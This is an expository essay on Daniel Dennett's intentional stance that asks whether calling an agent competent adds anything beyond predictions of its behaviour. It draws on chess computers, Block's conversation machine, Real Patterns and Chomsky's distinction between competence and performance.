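# Dennett's intentional stance: does ascribing competence say more than a prediction?

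## The intentional stance and the question about competence

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett named the method in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and went on to build a theory of mind around it. On his account, a thing has beliefs and desires if the method reliably predicts its behaviour, whether it is a person, a mouse or a machine.

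Besides beliefs and desires, people often ascribe competence, the ability to do something correctly across a range of cases. A hospital may describe a surgeon as competent, and a chess club may say the same of a program. If having beliefs is just a matter of being predictable, perhaps being competent is too, and the hospital has only predicted that the surgeon's operations will go well. But it may also have set a standard by which some of her results count as errors, or told patients that they may rely on her.

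### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and want to know its next move. Dennett used this case to separate three strategies.

If you know the program, you can follow its instructions and work out the reply. You are then taking the design stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour from its design, on the assumption that it works properly. The smallest parts you consider can be whole strategy-generating routines or individual transistors and switches, and you don't need to know what any part is made of. Typists took the design stance when they expected a bell near the end of the line. The prediction fails if the machine breaks down.

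The physical stance means predicting a thing's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. For the chess computer, this would mean tracing the input energy through the circuits until the machine printed a move. Dennett thought this was possible in principle but hopeless in practice, because there are far too many variables. People take the physical stance towards computers when something simple has gone wrong, such as a missing plug or flood water in the case. It is also the only stance from which anyone can predict a malfunction.

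By 1971 the best chess programs had grown too complex for even their own designers to predict by either method. A human opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the rules and goals of chess, and expect the machine to make it. An opponent who does this is taking the intentional stance, which assumes that the machine will work as designed and also that the design is optimal.

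The extra assumption gives a prediction another way to be wrong. If a programmer has entered too low a value for bishops, the chess machine will trade them for too little, even though nothing has broken. Someone who reads the program from the design stance will predict these bad exchanges exactly, while an opponent who expects the best move will miss them. If instead the program is sound but a wire has come loose, both predictors will be wrong, and only someone who inspects the wiring could have foreseen the failure.

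Rationality here means only optimal design relative to goals, constraints and the information the machine has, including misinformation. The predictor has to supply all of these. In chess, the constraints are simply the rules and the starting position. The information is harder to specify, because the machine's best move may depend on whether it has information that you can't see four moves ahead or that you have a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. Even then, several moves may be equally good, or you may not be a strong enough player to find the best one. Dennett called such predictions "very precarious", but they came true often enough to be useful, which he credited to the programmers.

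### How an intentional prediction runs

Ten years later Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the steps of the procedure. You decide to treat the thing as a rational agent, then work out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, you predict that it will do what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, you credit it with beliefs about the cat and the cheese, and with desires to eat and to stay alive. Without knowing anything about maze experiments, you can then predict that it will go for the cheese.

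Dennett's rule is to ascribe to a thing every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. Ascribing a false belief requires a special explanation, usually one that rests on true beliefs. For example, Smith thinks the shop is shut because Jones, whom he rightly takes to be well informed, told him so as a joke. The interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward. When a prediction fails, people first look for something the agent did not know or a goal whose importance to the agent they misjudged, and only then question its rationality. A single failure therefore seldom leads anyone to withdraw an ascription.

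The word "ought" appears throughout this recipe. The predictor works out what it would be appropriate for this mouse to believe, want and do, rather than tabulating how mice have behaved in the past. Dennett therefore wrote that such predictions have "a normative or logical basis rather than an empirical one".

Dennett thought that one could adopt the stance without committing oneself to a view of what the machine is really like. The decision, he wrote, "is pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong". The same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. A purist is free to refuse the intentional stance, but may lose games to the machine as a result. An *intentional system* is, by definition, a thing whose behaviour one can at least sometimes explain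 and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and the definition leaves open whether it really has them. One can call them beliefs, belief-analogues, information or "Intentional whatnots" without changing the calculation or the prediction.

### From "it will" to "it can"

These predictions all have the form "it will do X". An ascription of competence has the form "it can do X well", and neither follows from the other. A strong chess program on its easiest setting will lose to a child, although it can play well. A beginner who moves a rook at random may find the winning move without being able to play well. Performance, which is what an agent does on particular occasions, is affected by slips, interference and luck, so it is imperfect evidence of either competence or its absence.

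The two forms differ most when the agent is better than the person predicting. An amateur facing a much stronger chess program cannot predict its moves, since she would be as strong as the program if she could. Yet she can predict with great confidence that it will win, because she knows it is competent. Less specific predictions are generally safer. Dennett made the related observation that the intentional stance often fails to single out one chess move but narrows the many legal ones to perhaps half a dozen. Similarly, we cannot use it to predict a stock trader's exact purchases, but we may be able to predict that he will not buy utilities today.

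This suggests restating what the program can do as a prediction of what it will do. To say that the program can play well is to predict that at full strength, under ordinary conditions, it will beat most opponents in most games. On the *prediction-only view*, an ascription of belief or competence has no content beyond the predictions it supports. The view is stronger than it may sound, because its defenders can use conditional predictions (what the program would do if you attacked on the queen's side) and statistical ones as well as simple forecasts. Dennett gave a statistical example in his 1971 paper. If you ask a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred will say thirty-five. He allowed for a few who mishear the question, a few who are uncooperative and a few who make slips of the tongue.

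Anyone can check the figure of nine hundred by counting. But when we say that some of the others slipped, and so got wrong a sum they can do, we are classifying their answers as well as counting them. A defender of the prediction-only view will reply that this is just another prediction, namely that they will say thirty-five if asked again. Much of the dispute about competence depends on whether replies of this kind always succeed.

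### Did Dennett hold the prediction-only view?

The remark about whatnots fits it well, and so does the claim in *True Believers* that reliable predictability by the intentional strategy is "all there is to being a true believer". In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote Dennett's 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus among philosophers that strictly speaking there are no beliefs, though talk of them is "practically indispensable".

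Other passages do not fit a purely predictive reading. In the same 1981 lecture Dennett described belief as "a perfectly objective phenomenon". He said that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that its success is a matter of fact, and that observers who predicted everything from physics would still miss real patterns in human behaviour. He also ruled out trivial successes. One can predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes itself to be at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. The prediction comes true, but everyone already knew what the lectern would do, and the beliefs were chosen to fit. *Precis of the intentional stance* presents his analysis as the ground for a theory of the mind and its relation to the body, which is a lot to expect of a tool for prediction.

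The most awkward passage for the prediction-only view comes at the end of the 1971 paper. Dennett imagined a population of poor chess players whose games contain, on average, three illegal moves that neither side notices. He denied that they play a different game, with an "Official Tolerance Rule" that permits three. Anyone who says they do, he argued, has mistaken "what gets by in their world" for the rules the players are trying to keep. A statistician could forecast the three illegal moves per game quite accurately, and they would still be illegal. Dennett added that someone who wants only to predict what these people do should talk about their tendencies to push pieces of wood around a board instead of about chess moves, and he thought the same of belief.

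Two claims are easy to confuse here. Dennett held a form of interpretivism, the view that the best interpretation of an agent's behaviour fixes what the agent believes and wants. For him, the best interpretation is the most predictive one. This is a claim about what makes an ascription true, whereas the prediction-only view is about what people say when they make one. A driving test may settle who gets a driving licence, but the licence is a permission to drive, not a report on the test. Predictive success might likewise settle who is competent, while people who call someone competent do more than predict. Dennett clearly held the interpretivist claim. His texts support the prediction-only view in places, but the illegal moves count against it.

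### What a competence ascription might add

Suppose a clinic hires an interpreter between Portuguese and English and calls her competent. By doing so, the clinic may have introduced a standard of correctness, which is whatever determines which of her translations are right and which are wrong. If she regularly translates "twice a day" as "every two days", a careful listener can predict that she will do it again, but it is a mistake only relative to a standard.

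The description may also explain why her last fifty consultations went well. It attributes their success to her knowledge of both languages, rather than to the coincidence that all fifty patients had one of the few complaints her phrasebook covers.

People also act on the description of her as competent. The clinic stops booking a second interpreter to check her work. A licence is what an ascription entitles people to infer, expect or do once they accept it. The clinic has taken this ascription as a licence to rely on her, that is, to act on the assumption that she will interpret accurately. A patient may go further and trust her. On most philosophical accounts, trust involves something more than reliance, such as a readiness to feel betrayed, which people don't have towards a phrasebook.

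A defender of the prediction-only view can account for each of these. On this view, the standard is a prediction of what other speakers would correct, and the explanation is a prediction about patients with new complaints. The licence is what any well-supported prediction gives to those who accept it, and trust is a fact about the patient. The account of the standard seems the weakest, since other speakers can all make the same mistake.

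### Three grades of predictive equivalence

A direct test of the prediction-only view needs two ascriptions that yield the same predictions, so that one can ask whether anything still separates them. Such ascriptions are *predictively equivalent*, but the equivalence comes in three grades:

1. over observed behaviour: both fit everything that anyone has so far seen the thing do;
2. over all actual behaviour: both fit everything it ever does, past and future, watched or unwatched;
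3. over behaviour under every possible input: both also agree on what it would do in situations that it never meets.

There is a precedent in the philosophy of science. In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine (1970) noted that past evidence does not settle which physical theory is true, that adding future evidence does not settle it either, and that many people would say the same even of all possible observations.

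The chess computer shows how the grades can separate. One observer holds that the program wants to win and knows the rules. Another holds that it wants to win but believes that a pawn reaching the last rank can only become a queen, when the rules also allow a rook, a bishop or a knight. Both ascriptions fit all forty games on record, because the choice of a knight never mattered in them, either on the board or in any line worth calculating. But in a position where a new knight gives checkmate and a new queen loses, the observers will predict different moves. Their ascriptions therefore agree over observed behaviour but differ over possible inputs. If the owner scraps the machine before such a position arises, the ascriptions also agree over all its actual behaviour, yet it still seems that one observer was right about what the program could do.

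Other pairs of ascriptions give the same predictions at every grade. Dennett pointed out that one can credit the mouse with the belief that if there is a cat to the left, it had better not go left, or with a rule of inference that takes it from "cat to the left" to "better not go left." This looks like a choice between two ways of describing the mouse, and few people would say that they state different facts about it.

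Whether all such pairs are so harmless is partly a mathematical question. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) studies it in a simplified model inspired by Dennett, which the paper does not offer as a full account of his view. The model describes a system purely by its outward behaviour, as a *transducer*. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), defines a transducer as a pair (*p*, *t*), where *p* gives the probability of each output at the present step, and *t* takes the output that occurs and the input that arrives and returns a new transducer for the next step. Applied step by step, the pair covers every possible sequence of inputs, so it contains exactly what the strictest grade compares. An ascription in the model consists of an environment that the system supposedly takes itself to be in and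 an event that counts as success. The ascription is permissible if no other behaviour would make success more likely to occur at least once.

McGregor and colleagues found that every system has some permissible ascription, possibly a trivial one. If the system is deterministic, with no chance in its outputs, there is always an ascription for which its behaviour is the single best, and anyone who knows that ascription can predict what the system will do under any input. In general, many such ascriptions fit the same behaviour, and they can differ widely. As with the lectern, we can always ascribe to the system the belief that it will lose all hope of success unless it acts exactly as it does, but this ascription is nearly always useless. The model offers no way to rank sensible ascriptions above silly ones. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suspect that taking limits on memory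 and computation into account might fill it. Until someone fills it, more than one ascription can match the system's behaviour under every possible input, and a person who prefers one of them needs a reason other than its predictions of behaviour.

All three grades concern outward behaviour, but Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that intelligence also depends on how a system processes information inside. Two systems could match in everything they do and would do, and one might still be intelligent and the other not. His example was a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would but, he held, has no intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour and not to its inner processes. If Block is right, an ascription of intelligence can be false even when every prediction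 of behaviour drawn from it is true, and the same may be true of competence. A defender of the prediction-only view could also count predictions of what an engineer would find on opening the machine, but those are made from the design stance or the physical stance, and the chess player turned to the intentional stance because she could not make them.

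## The case that prediction is enough

Dennett's main argument for resting belief on prediction comes in *True Believers*. It starts from a dispute about what kind of question "does she believe it?" is. One party compares it to asking whether she has caught a virus: there is a fact inside her, and outsiders guess at it from the symptoms. The other party compares it to asking whether she has style or talent, where the answer depends on what the person asking is interested in. Dennett thought that each party was half right. His argument runs roughly as follows:

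1. Whether the intentional stance reliably predicts a thing's behaviour is an objective matter.
2. Only someone who adopts the stance can see the regularities that make it work, and only its success can confirm that they exist.
3. To be a believer, a thing needs nothing more than behaviour that the stance predicts reliably and in quantity.
4. So belief is objective, although only an interpreter can see it, and a thing believes whatever its most predictive interpretation includes among its beliefs.

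To support the first premise, Dennett compared the stance with astrology. If horoscopes predicted the lives of certain people, we could call those people "astrological systems", and it would be a fact who was one. As far as anyone knows, there are no such people, but if there were, we would also want to know why horoscopes worked for them, and the astrologers might not know.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which Dennett supported least. He pointed out that the stance works at least a little on clams, apple trees and even lightning. An electrician once told him to protect his water pump by giving lightning a more obvious path, because lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Dennett thought that trying to separate real believers from things we merely find it handy to treat as believers would go on forever unless somebody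 ended it by decree. That may be a good reason to stop looking for a boundary, but it doesn't show that prediction supplies one, and Dennett needed one to exclude the lectern.

### The lectern and the Martians

If the lectern has beliefs, then so does everything else, and the word "believer" is useless. Dennett objects that we chose the lectern's beliefs to fit, which is a fair criticism of the interpretation. He also objects that those beliefs told us nothing new, but this is partly about us, since it depends on what we already knew and what other methods we had.

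A householder may find it useful to think that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer, but an engineer who understands the device doesn't need to think of it that way. If a thing has no beliefs whenever there is an easier way to predict it, the thermostat has beliefs for the householder but not for the engineer. A physicist who could calculate the movements of every human body would have to say that we have no beliefs either. Dennett could not accept that a thing might have beliefs for one observer but not for a cleverer one, so he had to show that the cleverer observer would be missing something.

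Dennett took up a challenge from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians arrive who find us as simple as engineers find thermostats. They see Wall Street as a mass of particles and can calculate, days ahead, the closing Dow Jones average that will appear on the tape. They have never treated a human being as having beliefs or desires, and the challenge is to explain why they should start.

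Dennett answered with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. But the broker could have dialled with another finger or used other words, or a different broker could have made the call, and the market would have carried on the same. Similarly, an engine will run with spark plugs of many designs, and anyone who doesn't realise this doesn't understand the engine. The Martians have no category of "ordering 500 shares", so they miss every generalisation that uses it.

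In the same lecture, a Martian enters a prediction contest with a human. Both hear Mrs Gardner take a call from her husband, who is bringing his boss home within the hour, and ask him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop on the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after tracing a huge number of events, including the braking at a junction five miles away that prevents a crash. Dennett said the human's success would look like magic to the Martian.

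An audience member in Oxford objected that a Martian who included the human in his calculations would have predicted the human's prediction too. Dennett accepted this in a note but argued that a puzzle remained. The Martian would foresee that this lump of matter would produce a true sentence about a car, but he would not understand how it could, since the lump had no access to the events the Martian had needed for his own calculation. The Martian lacks an explanation here, even though he has forecast every event correctly, including the sentence.

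This makes the Martians a problem for the prediction-only view. If "the broker wants 500 shares" means nothing beyond the predictions it supports, then the Martians, who can already make all the predictions, know everything it means. Yet Dennett insisted they have missed something. A defender of the view can reply that they do lack one prediction, that the broker will get his order through *somehow*. They could calculate what would happen for each finger he might use, one case at a time, but they would never notice that the cases belong together. Whether noticing this counts as a further prediction depends on what a pattern is.

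### When is a pattern real?

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, approached this question through six pictures made of dots. A program printed each picture as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white to form five black bars, and Dennett added random errors to the printing. One picture shows the bars almost perfectly. Two others have 25 per cent noise, and the bars are still easy to see. The last has so much noise that nobody could tell it from a random scatter.

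To decide whether the bars are really there, Dennett asked how much information it would take to send each picture to someone else. Sending a picture dot by dot, as what he called a *bit map*, always takes 900 bits, one per dot. For the cleanest picture, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett turned this definition into a test for whether a pattern is real: a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

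Suppose nine of the 900 dots are the wrong colour. Picking out one dot takes ten bits, so listing the exceptions takes 90 bits, and describing the bars adds only a little. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the 225 exceptions takes 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 in the bit map. Other codes for scattered errors are shorter, but even the best possible one needs about 0.81 bits per dot, or some 730 bits, plus the description of the bars. That is less than a fifth shorter than the bit map, although anyone can see the bars at a glance. The last picture has no description shorter than its bit map, so on Dennett's test it contains no pattern, even though the same program printed it.

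One cannot cheat by naming each picture and sending only the name, because there are 2<sup>900</sup> possible pictures, and a system that names them all needs names up to 900 bits long. This suggests a better reply to the lectern objection than Dennett's from 1981. The beliefs ascribed to the lectern resemble a name made up for a single picture, and they compress nothing, whatever the observer already knows.

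Dennett moved from dots to minds using the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off, and one rule determines its next state. If exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, it stays as it is; if exactly three are on, it will be on; otherwise it will be off. In principle, such cells can form a working computer that plays chess against itself. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a comparable structure would need about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across.

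Here anyone can predict as the Martians do, since the rule is simple and nothing is hidden. But to predict the next chess move from the rule, you would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realises that the cells form a machine playing chess can work out White's best move in her head and predict that. Her prediction may fail, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine, but it takes far less work.

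### Two people who bet on different patterns

Dennett next imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for a high rate of error. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and allows for only 5 per cent error. Brown claims that his pattern is more real. Jones answers that he is getting just as rich, because his easier method lets him place more bets. Dennett thought there might be no ground for calling either of them wrong.

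The same can happen when two people interpret one agent. Dennett had already allowed in *True Believers* that two rival interpretations of a person might be about equally good, and better than any others. Suppose Jones and Brown bet on whether their colleague Ruth will arrive at nine. Jones thinks she wants to be punctual but isn't very good at it, and he allows for one late morning in four. Brown thinks she wants to walk her son to school first and doesn't much care about nine o'clock. He finds out when the school opens each day, so he loses only one bet in twenty. Ruth fails about once a week on Jones's account but hardly ever on Brown's, because Brown doesn't think she is trying to be punctual.

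Brown predicts Ruth's behavior more accurately, but Jones gets more predictions for the effort he spends. Dennett defines belief by appeal to the "most predictive" interpretation, and it is unclear which interpretation that is until someone decides how much effort a gain in accuracy is worth. Dennett accepted that such decisions are pragmatic and pointed out that engineers make them whenever they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

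The two men also disagree about which mornings are Ruth's mistakes, and we can't settle who is right by measuring the length of descriptions. In the dot pictures, an exception is only a place where the description does not fit. Dennett came close to this point when he printed a sentence full of misspellings and said that people may want to reproduce every deviation, keep the general rate of deviation without caring where it falls, or remove the noise, as a copy-editor does. A copy-editor who could predict every misspelling in a manuscript would still have to decide that they were misspellings, and she corrects them because she thinks the writer meant something else.

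So *Real Patterns* does grant more than prediction, though how much more is debatable. Dennett wrote that people also use talk of beliefs to understand one another and to organise their memories, but he held that all these uses depend on the predictive power of such talk. Someone who has a short description knows that there is an order to what would otherwise be an endless list, and Dennett's Martians lacked this knowledge. A defender of the prediction-only view could say that the short description is just a convenient package of predictions, but that leaves out the knowledge of the order.

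### The charge of instrumentalism

Many readers took Dennett for an instrumentalist, someone who holds that the terms of a theory are tools for prediction and do not describe anything real. His early work encouraged this reading. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, found hints in the 1971 paper that assuming complex systems, ourselves included, have beliefs is convenient but strictly speaking mistaken. By 1978 Dennett was defining belief as what one can predictively attribute to a thing, without suggesting that such attributions were mistaken.

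Dennett often compared beliefs with centres of gravity. One critic objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, and another that they are real. Dennett replied that physicists take them seriously because they help to represent real forces. His example of an equally precise point with no such use was "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he had ever lost. He thought beliefs deserve to be taken seriously for the same kind of reason as centres of gravity, and called his position "mild realism".

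In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett agreed with most of this and thought that Dennett had brought the charge on himself, because the word "stance" suggests that we are free to view a thing however we please. He advised Dennett to drop the word and say instead what a thing must be like before anyone may ascribe beliefs to it. He proposed a *unity condition*, under which talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only where it brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common.

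A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus produces one movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal might find food by many different sights, smells and sounds and get it by running, climbing or swimming. All these episodes have in common is that the animal does something likely to bring it food. Dennett had used a similar example in 1971, in which a mouse has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose to get food, and someone moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a sequence of movements, it would stop after four steps and jab at the air. Anyone who thinks it wants the food will expect a fifth step.

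The unity condition excludes the lectern and the thermostat, and it does not depend on how clever the observer is. It also applies to a real case that beim Graben (2018), in *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, discusses alongside Dennett's Martians. Physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water in an alternating magnetic field, and the spheres formed snakes. When a plastic bead attached to the end of a snake, the snake swam about, picked up loose spheres, grew and went faster. One of the physicists joked that it was hunting. Like the Martians, they understood the physics completely, yet they still found it natural to talk this way. beim Graben inferred that not every system open to the intentional stance is a true believer, which is more than Dennett would have conceded. The snake probably fails Bennett's condition, because one physical process of currents and magnetism accounts for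 all the episodes of "hunting".

Bennett also separated two questions that critics of Dennett tend to conflate: whether statements such as "Ruth believes that it is raining" are true, and whether there are such items as beliefs. The statements might be true even if it is a mistake to look for an object in Ruth's head that the noun "belief" names. Similarly, it can be a fact that an interpreter is able to translate Portuguese, even though her competence is not an object inside her.

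Byrne raised a different difficulty, which is that little of what we believe shows in what we do. You are walking alone through a forest and notice a rabbit in the grass. You walk on without reacting, and by the time you get home you have forgotten it. Someone who had filmed your walk could not tell whether you saw the rabbit. Still, you believed at the time that there was a rabbit ahead, and if you had met a hunter a moment later, you might have told him.

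The prediction-only view can allow for this, since it admits predictions about what a person would have done. But in this case almost everything the ascription predicts is about meetings that never took place. We also normally conclude that you would have told the hunter because we already think you saw the rabbit, and we have no separate facts about imaginary hunters from which to work out what you believed.

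### A machine that looks up its replies

Dennett thought that his test of belief was less shallow than it looked, because a thing could pass it only with the right sort of inner organisation. In *True Believers* he began with a thermostat so simple that it could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train just as well as temperature. Nothing inside it is specifically about heat. He then imagined giving it an eye to see people shivering, an ear to hear how cold they said it was, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold. It would also buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device more complicated inside and limits what else it could be used for. Eventually it would hardly work anywhere except in a heated room, and Dennett was then willing to say that it has beliefs about heat.

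Block's machine is meant to have the behaviour without the organisation. A person can type only finitely many strings of English sentences in an hour. Block supposed that a large team records every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types its second sentence. After you answer, it finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

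The machine can reply sensibly to anything you type during the hour, and programmers could in principle prepare it for a test of any length. Yet Block held that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. He chose to speak of a capacity instead of a tendency because someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid has no tendency to reply sensibly but is no less intelligent.

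Dennett's third premise seems to make the machine a believer, even though it contains nothing except the list. If you credit it with Aunt Bertha's opinions and wishes, you will predict its replies about as well as you would predict hers. You did not invent the beliefs to fit replies you already knew, and without the recordings you have no better method. The test in *Real Patterns* doesn't exclude the machine either, because it depends only on the data, and the machine's replies contain as much order as an intelligent person's would.

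Block explained why his machine is not intelligent by describing a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once. The man copies each one's moves in his game against the other, and he looks like a genius until you learn his method. The intelligence behind his moves is his opponents'. In the same way, if Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. But Block thought that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own whatever our parents contributed.

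Byrne discussed a similar case from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, which covers all human behaviour rather than just conversation. Martians control a brainless human body with a computer that stores, for every possible past and present stimulation, what a typical person would do next. Peacocke concluded that the body is a marionette and has no beliefs. Byrne found this debatable. He suspected that the Martians make the example more persuasive than it should be, since shrinking the computer and putting it inside the skull ought to make no difference.

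*True Believers* contains the material for a reply to Block, although it does not mention his machine. The reply is that the list would be impossibly long. If you have only a thousand sentences to choose from at each turn and type thirty of them in the hour, the programmers must prepare for 1,000<sup>30</sup>, or 10<sup>90</sup>, different sequences of remarks. The usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is about 10<sup>80</sup>. Dennett called this kind of growth *combinatorial explosion*. A small increase in what a system can deal with tends to multiply its internal complexity many times over. The brain is finite, compact and fast, so he concluded that it must use economical principles that it can extend indefinitely. By the same reasoning, anything in our world that holds a good conversation for an hour is not looking up its replies in a complete list.

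According to Podchaser's course notes, *The Mind as Computer*, Block replied that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because behaviourists were offering an analysis of the concept of intelligence. A correct analysis should hold even for machines that nobody could build.

The size of the list is a good defence if the third premise is about evidence, because it gives us reason to think that an actual thing with the right behaviour also has suitable inner workings. But Dennett said that predictability is "all there is" to being a believer. That sounds like a claim about what belief is, and the size of the list is irrelevant to it. The defence also assumes that inner workings matter to whether something is a believer, which they wouldn't if predictability were all there is.

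Block's argument may count less against ascribing competence than against ascribing intelligence. It depends on his machine being able to converse, so the machine is competent at conversation in the minimal sense of the word. Many people would hesitate to say so, perhaps for the same reason they would hesitate to say that a printed table of logarithms can do arithmetic.

### Loans of intelligence

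Dennett admitted in 1971 that the intentional stance presupposes rationality and does not explain it, which makes intentional theory "vacuous as psychology". When a psychologist calls an event in the brain a signal or a command, she assumes that some part of the brain can read the signal or carry out the command. Dennett called this assumption "a loan of intelligence". Until she explains how that part works without assuming more intelligence, her theory has a little man hidden in it.

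Dennett thought it was reasonable to use intentional terms first and explain them later. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner wanted to do without talk of beliefs and desires, and Dennett compared this to refusing all deficit spending. In this comparison, researchers in artificial intelligence borrowed and then repaid, because they began with a problem described in intentional terms, such as how to get a computer to consider the right information, and ended with a design that any engineer could follow. Dennett also thought that intentional theory was useful for some purposes. Game theory and much of economics assume rational agents, and they can predict what people do to the extent that people are well designed for playing games and trading.

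In *True Believers*, Dennett returned to the question of why the stance works. His short answer was that evolution has designed people to believe and want roughly what they ought to. He thought this was true but uninformative, because it does not explain how the machinery works. One hypothesis was that the brain contains a language of thought, with an inner sentence for each belief. Dennett thought some version of this would probably prove correct, but insisted that the success of the stance did not establish it. Many small processes might together produce orderly behaviour without any one of them containing the order. In *Real Patterns* he compared the rules of thought to the principles of aerodynamics, which a bird's wing conforms to although they are not written down inside the bird.

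Not every ascription of competence makes a claim about internal machinery. People called one another knowledgeable and skilful for thousands of years without any theory of the brain, and they weren't guessing about neurons. Someone who says that Ruth can speak Portuguese hasn't said how she does it, and the remark stays true whichever theory of the brain turns out to be right.

Ascribing competence seems to exclude luck. Bennett argued that ascriptions of belief and desire have to explain behaviour, and that a generalisation that is true only by accident cannot explain anything. Suppose we have seen an animal get food by running, swimming and climbing, and it now needs to dig. Unless something connects the earlier successes with this case, they don't support the prediction that it will dig. Bennett allowed two connections. Evolution may have kept the mechanisms behind these behaviours because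 they got the animal's ancestors food, or the animal may have learned from experience what works.

A defender of the prediction-only view can treat an ascription of competence as one more prediction, that the successes will continue in new conditions. This separates competence from luck in most ordinary cases, because lucky streaks end. It fits less well with how people reason. They expect the successes to continue because they think something other than luck produced them, and if they came to think it was luck, they would withdraw the ascription without waiting for the first failure.

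Even this does not settle what to say about Block's machine. Its good replies are no accident, since the programmers wrote every one of them. If the machine still lacks something that a competent speaker has, then the source of a competent speaker's success must be her own, as well as being something other than luck.

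## Competence and the record of performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky used *competence* for a speaker's knowledge of her language and *performance* for what she actually says and how she judges the sentences she hears. Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999) explain in *Reason and Rationality* that he wanted to account for people's ability to tell whether a sentence is grammatical without stopping to think. He proposed that every speaker has an internal grammar, a set of rules that covers infinitely many sentences, and that she relies on these rules whenever she speaks or listens, though she can't inspect them.

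A speaker also relies on memory and attention, which can fail. Most English speakers who hear "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing" will deny that it is a sentence. But suppose he wanted a car. Then "what what he wanted cost" is the price of the car, and "what what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany" is whatever that money would buy there, which was amazing. Each step repeats a construction that English speakers handle easily in shorter sentences. Samuels and colleagues attribute the denial to short-term memory, which processes nested clauses poorly. On Chomsky's account, the listener's grammar allows the sentence, and she makes a performance error when she rejects it.

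Chomsky's notion is more demanding than the everyday one, which implies nothing about rules in the brain.

### What a system should do and how it does it

Dennett (1981), in *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, divided the study of the mind along similar lines. He started from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, and distinguished two theories that could replace it. *Intentional system theory* is about what a rational agent with given beliefs and desires should do, treating the agent as a black box. *Sub-personal cognitive psychology* is about the machinery inside the agent. It is "sub-personal" because it deals with parts of a person, such as her brain and nerves, rather than the whole person.

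Dennett's prediction about how a thousand mathematicians would answer seven times five needs only intentional system theory. He expected it to hold just as well for any Martians with whom we could converse, because it depends on the correct answer and on the assumption that they are designed well enough to find it and want to give it. He concluded that the prediction's success doesn't confirm any particular account of how they are designed. Most mathematicians probably remember thirty-five from a table they learned at school, but they would have had to calculate 47 times 85 to get 3,995. Someone who knows only that they can multiply will expect the right answer in both cases, although the answers come from different processes.

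Lancaster University's lecture handout *Instrumentalism 2* describes a system called Mary, a second system that copies Mary's design, and a third, called Sally, with a different design. All three are the same intentional system.

Dennett thought there had to be a gap between the two theories, because a brain can respond only to physical features of its signals, whereas we describe people as responding to what things mean. In his *overview of my work in philosophy* (2010), he called brains "syntactic engines that can mimic the competence of semantic engines". A semantic engine would respond to meanings directly, which he held no brain can do. The most evolution can do is build brains that do the right thing reliably enough over the long run. An electronic calculator similarly responds to voltages, not numbers, but its makers arranged the circuits so that the voltages come out as they should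 if it were adding.

Hoffman (2003), who wanted to build artificial collaborators, complained in *A Reading of Daniel C. Dennet's Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* that the middle theory leaves the system a black box, labeling its internal states without describing any mechanism. He was more interested in Dennett's remark that a designer must put together a "bag of tricks" and hope that nature is kind. His complaint is fair for an engineer, but he would still need to know what the tricks were supposed to achieve before he could tell whether they worked.

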